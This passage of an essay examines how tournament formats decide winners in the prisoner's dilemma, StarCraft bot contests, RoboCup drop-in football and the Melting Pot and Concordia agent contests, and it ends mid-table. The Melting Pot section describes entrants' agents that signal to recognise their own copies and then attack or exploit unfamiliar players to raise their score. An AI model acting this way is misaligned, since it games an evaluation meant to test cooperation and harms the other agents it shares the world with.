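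This is weaker evidence against Tit-for-Tat than it seems, because finals between nice programs were decided by a few points in 600. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 against Tit-for-Tat's 595, which is what it would get by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two, when there is almost no time left for punishment. That strategy requires knowing the number of rounds, which Axelrod did not tell entrants in the second tournament.

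### Winning matches and scoring points

When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by matches won, Tit-for-Tat came last, with no wins. This ranking was essentially unrelated to the ranking by points, with a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

Most sports count wins, but doing so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would reward a poor strategy. A program that always defects can never score less than its opponent, so it never loses a match, but it gives up all the gains from cooperation. In a 2005 contest that allowed one program per team, the always-defect program came 44th of 50 on points. Axelrod had told his entrants to maximise their points, which is a more sensible aim for someone who wants to know how to do well in repeated dealings.

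Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament separated the two aims further. It included zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores in a long match. If x is the strategy's own average score per round and y is its opponent's, an extortionate version enforces

x − 1 = k × (y − 1), with k greater than 1

so its gain over mutual defection is always k times the opponent's. It never loses a long match. A generous version called ZD-GTFT-2 instead enforces

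3 − x = 2 × (3 − y)

so it falls short of full cooperation by twice as much as its opponent does, and never wins a match. Yet the generous version does better on points. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's 63, and ZD-GTFT-2 came first, with 2.834 points a round. Tit-for-Tat was fourth. This result depends on the field too. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) cites a tournament with more than 200 strategies in which no zero-determinant strategy placed near the top.

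### Tit-for-Tat in other fields

Knight and colleagues also come closest to answering the 2015 critique. They recovered the original code for the second tournament's programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31%. They then added every possible combination of up to four newer strategies from a library of 209. Tit-for-Tat still won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies were added. Its second victory was therefore much less fragile than its first, which removing one program would have overturned. The code for the first tournament is lost, and the blog Un peu de math reports an attempted reconstruction in which Grofman's program, originally fourth, won instead.

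But the second field was unusually favorable to Tit-for-Tat. Entrants had seen the results of the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled the winner or cooperated well with it. On average, programs cooperated 75% of the time. Knight and colleagues also confirmed Axelrod's finding that results against just five of the programs predict nearly all the differences in overall score, so the field was less varied than its size suggests.

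When the team put all 272 strategies into one tournament, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the strategies above it were developed with machine learning. They had an advantage because their developers had trained them against a large collection of well-known strategies, many of which were probably in this field. Random errors also hurt Tit-for-Tat, which answers an accidental defection with a deliberate one. When 1% of moves went wrong in the original field, Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of Tit-for-Tat. Knight (2025) concludes in a post that Axelrod's field was particularly well suited to Tit-for-Tat and that generalising from it is a mistake.

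The payoffs may also matter. Rapoport and colleagues suspected that Tit-for-Tat would not win if the reward for defecting alone and the penalty for cooperating alone were both much larger than in Axelrod's version. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### The Southampton team

Axelrod's entrants could influence the field only by submitting one program each. The organisers of the 2004 anniversary tournament let researchers submit several, and a team from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain their method. The programs formed four groups of 28. In the basic design, one program in a group is the leader and the rest are ordinary members, and a match goes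 as follows:

1. Each program opens with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, whatever its opponent does. Leaders and ordinary members have different sequences.
2. The program compares its opponent's opening moves with the sequences that its own side uses.
3. If an ordinary member recognises its leader, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects. The leader gets 5 points a round and the member gets none.
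4. If two ordinary members recognise each other, they both cooperate and get 3 points a round.
5. If an ordinary member meets an outsider, it defects for the rest of the match, so the outsider gets at most 1 point a round.
6. If the leader meets an outsider, it plays Tit-for-Tat.

Not counting the opening moves, each helper gives its leader 1,000 points over 200 rounds and gives a rival at most 200. Two programs that aren't colluding can each get at most 600 by cooperating.

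Southampton took the top three places under the standard rules. Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Southampton's best program scored 117,057 and the best outsider 100,611. The team's own simulations show that the leader's play had little to do with this. In a field with 18 other programs, where one move in ten went wrong, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.568 points a round. An ordinary Tit-for-Tat program in the same tournaments averaged 2.103, though the two played almost identically against outsiders.

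The helpers also affected the order of the programs they were not helping. The best outsider in 2004 was GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich think it did well because about half of the field always defected against outsiders, and GRIM lost few points trying to cooperate with them. Their own OmegaTitForTat, which sometimes tries to restore cooperation, finished seven points behind GRIM.

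Slany and Kienreich had a similar scheme, with more than 10,000 clones to serve one leader, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They estimate that with 100 extra helpers, their leader would have scored about 196,000 and Southampton's best program about 137,000. With that many helpers, the result depends mostly on how many copies each team can enter.

### Attempts to prevent collusion

The 2004 rules allowed teams, but *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* quotes a complaint that Southampton's method "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", in which the prisoners cannot communicate. Billings had foreseen the problem in 1999 and let people submit more than one rock-paper-scissors program only if neither lost heavily to the other in order to "stack the results". If in doubt, Billings would accept only the last entry or score the programs' match as a draw.

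A rule like this works only if the organisers know which programs belong together. Slany and Kienreich entered two cooperating programs under an invented person's name, apparently without the organisers noticing. Collusion is also hard to tell from coincidence. In the 2005 contest that allowed one program per team, two low-scoring entries seemed to let the winner exploit them. But they behaved the same way towards OmegaTitForTat, whose creators had no arrangement with them, so this was probably a coincidence. Slany and Kienreich also prove that no procedure can always determine whether a set of programs is colluding.

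Organisers can limit the number of entries instead. The 2005 organisers allowed 20 per institution, but by then more researchers were entering teams of programs. Three teams had programs in the top four of the event without random errors.

Another option is to eliminate low scorers, as the run-off rule does. Programs that sacrifice themselves should then drop out early, leaving their leader with nobody to exploit. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) describes this weakness of teams in evolutionary contests, where successful programs multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Rogers and colleagues report that such formats were moderately effective against teams when there were no errors.

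Elimination works less well against teams when moves sometimes go wrong. Honest programs struggle to keep cooperating because they retaliate for accidents, while team members that have recognised each other ignore accidents between themselves. In Rogers and colleagues' simulations, the helpers earned so much from one another that they ranked just below their leader. With five team programs in the field, one of them won 96% of ordinary round robins and 55% of run-offs. The next most successful program won 20% of the run-offs. The team won every time when the organiser removed the program with the lowest total score so far, rather than the lowest score in the latest round, because outsiders dropped out first and the helpers became a growing share of the field.

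Clones can cooperate with one another without any of them making a sacrifice. Members of an online forum held an evolutionary contest in which each program names a number from 0 to 5 and keeps that many points if the two numbers add up to no more than 5. A group of players who had agreed in advance to cooperate beat everyone else, and then those who broke the agreement beat the rest of the group. In a later version with 54 programs, entrants could read one another's source code. Eight players submitted clones that would check each other's code, cooperate for 90 rounds and then compete freely. Another player got past the check by hiding an unusual control character in a comment, which made the clones misread where a line of code ended.

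## StarCraft tournaments: early rushes in a long round robin

StarCraft: Brood War, a computer war game from 1998, is far more complicated than rock-paper-scissors or the prisoner's dilemma, but a program that opened every game with the same quick attack still came second out of 22 in a 2015 contest. The fourth-place program beat every other entrant head to head, including the one that came second.

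### The game and the 4-pool rush

Each player runs a base and an army. Workers gather the minerals and gas needed for buildings, fighting units and more workers, and a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The three races, Terran, Protoss and Zerg, have different units. Both sides act at the same time. Each sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, so it has to send scouts to learn what the other is doing. Since 2009, an interface called BWAPI has let programs, usually called bots, play the full game.

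Early in the game, a player has to divide its income between growth and fighting strength. An expansion, or second base, brings in more money later but leaves fewer fighters now. Churchill and Kelly (2019), in *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition*, describe the resulting cycle, in which a rush (a very early attack) beats expanding, expanding beats building defences, and building defences beats a rush.

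The 4-pool is an extreme Zerg rush. A player starts with four workers and normally keeps adding more. In a 4-pool, it adds none at first and saves up for a spawning pool, the building it needs to produce small, fast fighters called zerglings. These reach the enemy base within the first few minutes. If they don't win the game then, the attacker is left with very little income against a defender that has kept growing. To stop the attack, the defender usually has to pull workers off mining to fight, which few bots could do in 2015.

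### Three contests

Bots have competed in three main annual contests. AIIDE and CIG take their names from academic conferences, and SSCAIT, the Student StarCraft AI Tournament, runs online. The table shows how they worked in the 2017 season, according to *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, who include organisers of all three.

| | AIIDE | CIG | SSCAIT |
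|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 28 | 20 | 78 |
| Format | round robin | round robin | round robin, then a bracket for the top 16 |
| Round-robin games per pair | 110 | 125 | 2 |
| Total round-robin games | 41,580 | 23,750 | 6,006 |
| Maps | announced since 2011 | hidden until 2015, announced since 2016 | announced |

The first AIIDE tournament, in 2010, also used a bracket, with random pairings, double elimination and best-of-five matches. One organiser started every game by hand on two laptops, so the main event had only about 60 games. Some people complained that the result depended heavily on the luck of the pairings. For 2011, new organisers wrote software that ran games automatically on many computers, which let them play 2,340 games in the same amount of time, 30 for each pair of bots. They also switched to a round robin ranked by percentage of games won, which is the total-score rule with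 wins as the score.

More games reduce the effect of luck. If games were independent, chance would typically shift the win rate of a bot that wins 80% of the time by about 3 percentage points over the 154 games of SSCAIT's round robin, and by about 0.7 points over the 2,970 games each bot played at AIIDE.

CIG's organisers changed their rules to encourage more general skill. They kept the maps hidden so that bots would have to cope with unfamiliar ones, but stopped in 2016 after finding that entrants rarely used map knowledge. That year they also tried to make it harder to win just by exploiting weak bots. They split the field at random into two groups, and the better half of each group went on to a final round robin with all saved data deleted. They dropped the two-stage format the next year because entrants did not seem to have changed their strategies for it and it appeared to make little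 difference to the results.

### AIIDE 2015

The 2015 contest ran for two weeks on 12 virtual machines. Its 22 bots played 20,788 games on ten maps, about 90 for each pair. The organisers' report, AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), gives these results for the top five:

| | Games won | Average game length (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| tscmoo | 88.52% | 12:06 |
| ZZZKBot | 87.83% | 6:35 |
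| Overkill | 80.69% | 11:15 |
| UAlbertaBot | 80.20% | 10:47 |
| Aiur | 73.02% | 14:11 |

ZZZKBot, by the software engineer Chris Coxe, played a 4-pool, an early zergling rush, in every game. Coxe started writing the first version in mid-July, and by early September the bot had won CIG, winning 81% of its games on maps that the organisers had not announced. The hidden maps did not hinder this strategy, because a bot with no defence against zerglings struggles on almost any map.

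UAlbertaBot, from the University of Alberta, played as a random race, so opponents had to scout to find out which race they were facing. It was the only bot at AIIDE to win more than half of its games against every opponent, which makes it the Condorcet winner. It came fourth because it lost more games to the rest of the field than the top three did. On the same results, the run-off rule would have put it first.

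ZZZKBot lost only 230 games, about 80 of them to two opponents. UAlbertaBot beat it at least 45 times, and Overkill beat it roughly 35 times, according to Overkill's own saved records. ZZZKBot must therefore have won about 91% of its games against the other 19 bots.

The blog post *what Overkill learned* totals Overkill's records, which also show how much the right opening depended on the opponent. Overkill had one fairly early attack and two openings that put growth first. Against ZZZKBot, the early attack won 46% of 80 games, while the growth openings lost all 16 of theirs. Against Ximp, a bot that plays slowly, the greedier of the two growth openings won 93% of 57 games.

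After the contest, three of the top bots played Djem5, one of the best Protoss players outside Korea. Djem5 sent a worker to scout ZZZKBot's base, saw the rush coming and built photon cannons, which are fixed defences. ZZZKBot kept sending zerglings into the cannons until it lost. The second game went the same way.

This clearly showed brittleness, but the score alone does not distinguish ZZZKBot from the other two bots, because Djem5 also won all three games against tscmoo and both against UAlbertaBot. The organisers noted that bots built for thousands of games may take risks that make less sense in a short match. They had forgotten to copy tscmoo's saved data after its first game, so it repeated a plan that had just failed.

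### Learning between rounds

Since 2012 AIIDE has let bots save data about their opponents. Each bot has one folder it can write to during a game and another it can read from. In each round, every pair of bots plays once on one map. When the round ends, the organisers' software copies the contents of each bot's write folder into its read folder. Every bot can therefore use its results from all completed rounds, and none gains an advantage from the order of games within a round.

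Most bots use this to choose among a few prepared strategies. MegaBot, for instance, contains three older bots. Before each game it usually picks the one with the best record so far, but sometimes it picks at random in case another would do better. After the game, it adjusts that bot's record, giving recent results more weight.

In 2015 Aiur raised its score from 63% after 20 rounds to 73% after 90. It chose among six strategies and kept separate records for each opponent and map size. *AIUR learning results from AIIDE 2015* gives each strategy's results against tscmoo, the eventual winner. Four of the strategies lost all 19 games between them, and a defensive one won 25% of its 16 games. The sixth, a fast attack that flies four fighters into the enemy base, won 38% of its 55 games. Aiur never beat tscmoo regularly, but it stopped using the strategies that never worked.

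The length of a contest therefore affects which abilities it measures. A longer round robin gives more precise results, but it also rewards learning more. The top places in 2015 were close enough that if the contest had ended after about half as many games, the number played in 2014, ZZZKBot would have won and UAlbertaBot, which did no learning in 2015, would have been third.

The effect was larger in 2017. Iron, the previous year's winner, led for most of the contest. It used the same opening plan every game, adjusting to what its opponent built, and saved nothing between games. Its win rate slowly fell as other bots found better replies. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which both learned between games, passed it near round 85 of 110. ZZZKBot won 83.11% of its games, PurpleWave 82.35% and Iron 81.52%.

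Whether the late rounds improved the ranking depends on what the ranking is for. Adapting to an opponent is a skill, and a player that becomes easier to beat with every meeting has a real weakness. But these bots had 110 games against opponents whose programs could not be changed during the contest. Someone who expected to face each opponent only a few times would have done better to follow the early standings, which Iron led.

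### What ZZZKBot had become by 2017

The organisers wrote in 2015 that they doubted ZZZKBot would do so well again now that everyone knew its strategy. It came second in 2016 and first in 2017, but by then it had more than one attack. Coxe's *ZZZKBot Survey* lists four rushes for the 2017 version: the 4-pool, zerglings with a speed upgrade, hydralisks (which shoot from a distance) and mutalisks (which fly). The bot could also build fixed defences, but it never expanded beyond a single base.

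ZZZKBot looked up its opponent's name before each game. For some opponents Coxe had chosen a rush and a number of defences in advance. From then on, the bot used a simple rule:

1. If the current settings won the last game in the same situation (the same opponent, map and starting position), use them again.
2. If they lost, keep them anyway as long as the bot has won at least 80% of its games against this opponent, or has lost no more than four in total.
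3. Otherwise, try other settings that have won against this opponent in a broader set of situations, such as on other maps.
4. If there are none that look good enough, pick settings at random, with some more likely than others.

Learning does not fully explain ZZZKBot's success. The version that won CIG that summer recorded its results but did not use them. It won 82.06% of its games, against 77.36% for second-placed tscmoo. The settings for named opponents probably mattered a good deal. ZZZKBot's *Changes*, a log of its versions, describes a November 2017 release as weaker than the contest versions because it lacked those settings. It also says the release would probably do badly at SSCAIT, where a bot has few games to learn from. The same release made the bot work properly on any map and under any player name.

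AIIDE's rules made this kind of preparation easier. The organisers publish every bot's source code after the contest, partly so that newcomers can build on it. They also re-enter bots from the previous year that won at least 30% of their games and have no new version. Six of the 28 bots in 2017 returned this way, so anyone could practise against them beforehand.

Coxe called the 2017 ZZZKBot "a cheesy N-trick pony". Players call a trick cheesy if it works only on unprepared opponents. Coxe thought the bot's only strength was that many other bots were vulnerable to such attacks, and that it would be useless against people. That was a little too harsh, because in an event after CIG 2017 it beat a novice and a mid-level player, then lost to the professional Byung-Gu Song. Each person played it only once, so none could learn from a loss.

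Churchill and Kelly (2017), in *2017 Starcraft AI Competition*, found a cycle that ran through the entire top ten. ZZZKBot beat PurpleWave, PurpleWave beat tenth-placed Steamhammer, and so on until seventh-placed McRave beat ZZZKBot. The top ten therefore had no Condorcet winner, meaning a bot that beat each of the others head to head.

### CherryPi's second chance at SSCAIT

Learning can also decide a bracket if two bots meet more than once. CherryPi, from Facebook's AI research group, won 69% of its games at AIIDE in 2017 and finished sixth. That winter it reached the SSCAIT bracket, where it lost 0–3 to KillerBot in the third round. The bracket was double elimination, so CherryPi continued in the losers' half, won every match there and beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final.

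Čertický and colleagues attribute this to what CherryPi had learned from the earlier games. It chose from a fixed list of strategies using an algorithm called UCB1, which in its standard form gives each strategy the score

w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of games in which the bot has used that strategy, w is how many of them it won, and N is the total number of games with all strategies. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours those that the bot has seldom tried. A strategy that keeps losing therefore gives way to others, though the bot may return to it later.

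KillerBot won five of its nine games against CherryPi but lost the title. Each bot lost one match in the bracket. CherryPi lost early enough to recover, while KillerBot lost in the final, and there was no further match. In a round robin ranked by games won, all nine games would have counted equally.

Setup mistakes can also distort a short final. After Monster and Stardust played for the 2020–21 SSCAIT title, it turned out that a mix-up over how one of them was coded for the tournament's maps had affected that bot. The official result stood, but *AI showmatch Monster vs Stardust* announced a best-of-nine rematch for people who wondered how the two would do at full strength.

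### Did rushes fade?

In January 2017, the developer of LetaBot, another entrant, predicted on the StarCraft community site Team Liquid that bots that could only rush would disappear from the top places. Most of the best bots could already hold off nearly any attack from a single base, and the developer expected them to fix the remaining gaps. ZZZKBot's victory that autumn showed that the prediction was premature, but the same version came tenth out of 27 when the organisers re-entered it in 2018.

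The next winners had a wider range of strategies. SAIDA, from a team at Samsung, won in 2018. According to MIT Technology Review, the team hand-coded it to choose a strategy based on what the opponent was doing. Locutus, the 2019 winner, mostly built up its economy and fought with basic units, but also had some trick openings aimed at common weaknesses in bots. PurpleWave, which came second, mixed aggressive, economic and "delightfully cheesy" plans.

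Rushes thus survived as one option among several, as expected from the cycle of rushing, expanding and defending. If nobody rushed, bots could skip early defences and spend the money on growth, and rushes would work again. A reader of the LetaBot post raised this point, and the author agreed that rushes would remain useful against greedy openings.

UAlbertaBot, which relies on rushing, won 80% of its games in 2015 but only 27% in 2021 and 30% in 2023, when it finished eighth of nine. According to *AIIDE 2023* (2023), it was still rushing with all three races. Even so, it won 65% of its games against McRave, which finished three places above it.

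### Stardust's 95.63%

Stardust won the 2021 AIIDE contest with 95.63% of its games, far ahead of BananaBrain's 79.70%. It won at least 84% of its 150 games against each of the nine other entrants, and between 90% and 98% of its games on each of the ten maps. Its place therefore did not depend on lopsided wins over weak bots, as ZZZKBot's did in 2015. It would also have finished first under the run-off rule, or if any one opponent had been missing. These results are good evidence that Stardust was broadly strong within that field.

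The field was small, however, and a win percentage is hard to interpret without knowing who the opponents were. In 2021, successive versions of Steamhammer, a long-running bot by Jay Scott, won 66% of their games in SSCAIT's round robin of 55 bots, 50% among ten bots at AIIDE, and none in a knockout tournament for six mostly elite bots. Its *tournament history* describes the knockout entry as "best version ever, worst result ever".

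Stardust lost its lead in 2023, when BananaBrain won AIIDE with 84.54% to Stardust's 83.43%. Stardust was again the only bot to win more than half of its games against every opponent, so, as in 2015, ranking by total score did not put the Condorcet winner first. BananaBrain took the lead only around round 145 of 290, so a contest half as long might have had a different winner.

Much of the difference came from games against UAlbertaBot, the rush bot in eighth place. BananaBrain won 99% of its games against it, and Stardust won 91%. Without those games, the two leaders would have had almost equal win rates, at about 82.6% and 82.3%.

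Stardust won 52% of its games against BananaBrain, which is close enough to half that luck could explain the lead. The choice of maps mattered much more. *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot* shows that BananaBrain's win rate against Stardust ranged from 14% on one map to 86% on another. Each figure rests on only about 29 games, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. With a different set of maps, either bot could have won their series easily, even if CIG's organisers were right that few entrants deliberately used map knowledge.

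Cycles still occurred in 2023. PurpleWave won 60% of its games against McRave, McRave won 89% against Microwave, and Microwave won 71% against PurpleWave. These three bots finished third, fifth and sixth.

The AIIDE contest is still running, but its field shrank from 28 bots in 2017 to 11 in 2025, when Steamhammer came sixth with 49%. The opposition may now be changing faster than before. Scott (2026), in *Steamhammer*, reports that the version of the bot that plays a random race had improved by October 2026 but lost rating points on a public ladder because its opponents had improved rapidly in the preceding months. Scott suspects that their developers were using AI to write code.

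## RoboCup, Melting Pot and Concordia: playing with unfamiliar teammates

In a team game, a program's results depend on its partners as well as its opponents. A developer who controls the whole team can tune its members to one another without making any of them good at working with other partners. The organisers of RoboCup, a robot football competition, and of two research contests, Melting Pot and Concordia, tried to test this broader ability to cooperate by giving entrants unfamiliar teammates.

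### Robot football

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition that began in 1997, has several football leagues. In the Standard Platform League, every team uses the same small humanoid robot, the Nao, so the teams differ mainly in their software. The 3D simulation league uses simulated Naos. The 2D league represents players as circles on a flat pitch, which leaves out walking and vision and emphasizes tactics.

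The main Standard Platform event usually has one or more group round robins followed by an eight-team knockout, according to Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*. Matches have two ten-minute halves and the robots need regular maintenance, so organisers can't run thousands of games as StarCraft organisers do.

One laboratory normally programs all the players on a team, so they can rely on conventions that other teams don't share. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) describe the conventions of their own team, UT Austin Villa, in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*. Each robot sends the others a bid based on its position relative to the ball. The highest bidder goes to the ball, and the rest divide the remaining roles, such as defender and midfielder, by importance and distance. The system depends on teammates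 sending bids and accepting the outcome. Teams also prepare for their opponents, and Genter and colleagues mention robots that change formation to suit different types of opponent.

### How far short formats stray from the long-run order

Budden, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Simulation leagues*, measured how much the small number of matches affects the result. They took the top eight 2D teams from 2012 and from 2013 and had every pair play about 1,000 games, or some 28,000 games for each year. A win earned three points and a draw one. They added up each team's average points against its seven opponents and treated the resulting order as the true ranking. They then calculated the distance between that order and the official one:

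d = |a₁ − t₁| + |a₂ − t₂| + … + |a₈ − t₈|

where a is a team's place at the event and t is its place in the long run. Swapping two neighbouring teams gives a distance of 2. The largest possible distance for eight teams is 32, and a random order would average 21.

| Year | Format for the top eight | Games | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | small groups, semifinals and placing matches | 20 | 12 |
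| 2013 | double elimination and placing matches | 16 | 12 |
| 2014 | full round robin and placing matches | 32 | 4 |

The first two results were more than halfway from the long-run ranking to a random order. In 2012 Helios won ahead of WrightEagle, which had the better long-run record, although games between the two were almost exactly even. Yushan finished seventh that year but ranked third in the long run. In 2013 Axiom finished fourth but ranked last of the eight teams in the long run, while Cyrus finished last but ranked fifth.

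Budden and colleagues proposed the format in the last row. After a single round robin, first plays second, third plays fourth, and so on. They estimated how it would have done in earlier years by using real scores where they existed and long-run averages for the missing pairings, which gave distances of 4 for 2012 and 6 for 2013. These distances are probably too low, because the averages came from the same games that defined the true ranking. In a fairer test, they drew 10,000 random tournaments in each format from the individual games. The proposed format again came closest to the true ranking, and double elimination did worst. RoboCup adopted the proposal for 2014. A second paper from that year, also called *Simulation leagues*, gives the distance of 4 for the real event, for which Budden and colleagues repeated the long round robin.

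The experiment doesn't separate the structure of a format from its length, since the formats finished in order of how many games they used. The true ranking is also only a total-score ranking over the same eight teams. In 2013, on average points, Yushan beat Oxsy, Oxsy beat Cyrus and Cyrus beat Yushan. These three took places three to five, and their order depended partly on their results against the other five. Even a very long round robin can't measure how well a team's players would do alongside players from other teams.

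### Drop-in games

In 2013, three RoboCup leagues introduced drop-in challenges, in which players from different laboratories form a team, as in a pickup game. In the simulation leagues, a player's score was the average goal difference of the teams it played on. A weak player can win one match thanks to strong teammates, but this luck should even out over many line-ups.

| | Standard Platform | 2D | 3D |
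|---|---|---|---|
| Teams taking part | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Players on each side | 5 | 7, including a standard goalkeeper | 10 |
| Games at the event | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Score | goal difference plus judges' marks | goal difference | goal difference |
| Games replayed afterwards | – | 4,200 | 630 |

Four matches between physical robots are too few for luck to even out, so the Standard Platform League added human judges. Three judges scored each player from 0 to 10 for teamwork, with instructions to ignore individual skill. The organisers rescaled goal difference so that the best team got 10, then added it to the teamwork score.

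The 2D organisers also cut each side from 11 players to seven to prevent a shortcut. Most teams in that league had built on agent2d, a public code release with ready-made formations for 11 players. Players built on it could have taken up matching positions without adapting to anyone.

MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the simulated challenges with every possible combination of teams, five times each. In 2D, AUTMasterminds came last at the event but third over the 4,200 replays. In 3D, UT Austin Villa tied for seventh at the event but came second over the 630 replays.

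WrightEagle won the main 2D event in 2013 and was also the best team in the 28,000 games that Budden and colleagues ran. Yet it came last of nine in the drop-in replays, where its sides lost by an average of 6.2 goals, compared with 3.4 for the next-worst team. The scores alone do not show why. Drop-in players could use the message format that came with agent2d, so players built on that code may have found it easier to cooperate with one another.

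WrightEagle was an exception. *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017) quotes the challenge organisers' finding that, in all three leagues, players that did better in ordinary football tended to do better in drop-in games. For the 3D league, MacAlpine's *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* gives rank correlations between ordinary and drop-in performance of 0.58 in 2013, 0.79 in 2014 and 0.73 in 2015. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

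The 2015 figure comes from 1,260 replayed games. Rankings from the eight drop-in games at the event itself had almost no correlation with the main event rankings (about 0.01). FUT-K, second in the main event, came ninth in the eight games and fifth in the replays. CIT3D, ninth in the main event, came second in the eight games and seventh in the replays. Someone who saw only the eight games might have concluded that playing with strangers was an entirely separate skill.

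The Standard Platform League made its drop-in contest compulsory in 2014. The contest had 25 entrants and 15 games that year, and 27 entrants and 19 games in 2015. The organisers scheduled each player for six to eight games, with 18 to 26 different teammates. They announced the line-ups between half an hour and a few hours before each match, to prevent teams from making arrangements. The league kept its judges because it still played fairly few games, and organisers in the 3D league found that goal differences settled down only after about half of all possible line-ups had played.

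Some teams have won both the main competition and the drop-in games. In the 2013 Standard Platform League, B-Human won the main competition and had the best goal difference and judges' marks in the drop-in games. In 2017, NimbRo won the main tournament, the drop-in games and the technical challenges in a league for larger humanoid robots, as its members report in *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018).

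### Melting Pot and the agents that recognised one another

Drop-in footballers all want their side to win, but Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds, covers situations where players' interests partly conflict. Its designers worried that agents trained together would overfit to one another's behaviour. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that such agents can appear to make progress while being extremely brittle.

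*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 contest, which used four of these worlds. In Clean Up, seven players eat apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries of different colours, and the dominant colour ripens faster. In the third world, eight players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, then play the prisoner's dilemma with whoever they meet. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls, break into one another's rooms and can knock one another out of the game.

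Entrants could train their agents in these worlds as much as they liked. The organisers then mixed copies of the agents with background players that the entrants had not trained with. In some scenarios the entrant's agents were the majority and had to cope with visitors, while in others they were visitors themselves. The score was

(r − worst) / (best − worst)

where r is the average reward of the entrant's own agents, and "worst" and "best" are the results of reference agents in the same world. As *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes in a reanalysis of the entries, a score above 1 means that the agents did better than the best reference agent. The organisers averaged these scores over scenarios and worlds. What happened to the background players did not count.

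The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Teams scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out, including the 12 | 23 | 8 |

Trivedi and colleagues give only these counts for the earlier phases, so we can't tell how far scores fell, if at all, from public to held-out scenarios. The counts suggest no general collapse. But the final was only partly a fresh test, because teams had spent ten days using scores on 12 of its scenarios to adjust their agents. The organisers also suspected afterwards that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones too closely.

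A team called Marlshmallows won with rules written by hand for each world. Its agents worked as follows in Territory: Rooms:

1. At the start, each agent turns and fires its wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence.
2. If a neighbour does not perform the same sequence, the agent treats it as an outsider.
3. When two players first see each other later on, the team's agents fire the beam as a greeting. A player that fires it more than eight times must be an outsider, because there are only eight other players to greet.
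4. The agents attack outsiders, taking advantage of the delay before an outsider that has just fired its weapon can fire again.
5. From time step 70, the agents also break through walls to take over unclaimed or outsider-held areas.

In Clean Up, the team's agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water went to clean the river and the others began eating apples. Once enough other players were in the water, the cleaners also went to eat apples, which left more of the cleaning to outsiders. Two other leading teams, rookie and monkey_king, also used opening routines to recognise their own agents.

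This is much the same trick that the University of Southampton's programs used in the prisoner's dilemma. Melting Pot had hidden the other players to test cooperation with strangers, but that did not prevent the trick, because an agent can notice that strangers have not given the signal without knowing anything about them. Agents could also profit easily from recognizing their own copies when each entrant supplied several copies and only their rewards counted. In one recording of submitted agents, two of them killed the only outsider and then shared the territory.

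Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams' agents often left the background players with poor results, especially when those agents followed handwritten rules. The top two teams also did very well in a few worlds and badly in others, which is possible when scores are averaged across worlds. In hindsight, the organisers would have ranked teams on each world separately, made the scenarios more varied and used several measures of how well the whole group did. They had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between their own kind and outsiders, and had not planned for participants who would program their agents to do so.

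### Concordia and the final among entrants

Many of the same organisers ran the Concordia contest for language-model agents in 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by paying for a better model. Entrants wrote only the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory, calculations and prompting the model.

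The agents talked and acted in five kinds of story. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. A separate program, the game master, decided the result of each action. As in Melting Pot, an entrant's agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that benefited others too, but included some uncooperative players to see whether agents would let themselves be exploited.

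Teams could test one agent a day on public scenarios for two months. The organisers then scored the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and new background players. They used Elo ratings because raw scores were not comparable between scenarios. Finally, the top five agents and the organisers' reference agent played one another.

| Agent | Place with the organisers' players | Elo | Place in the final | Elo |
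|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
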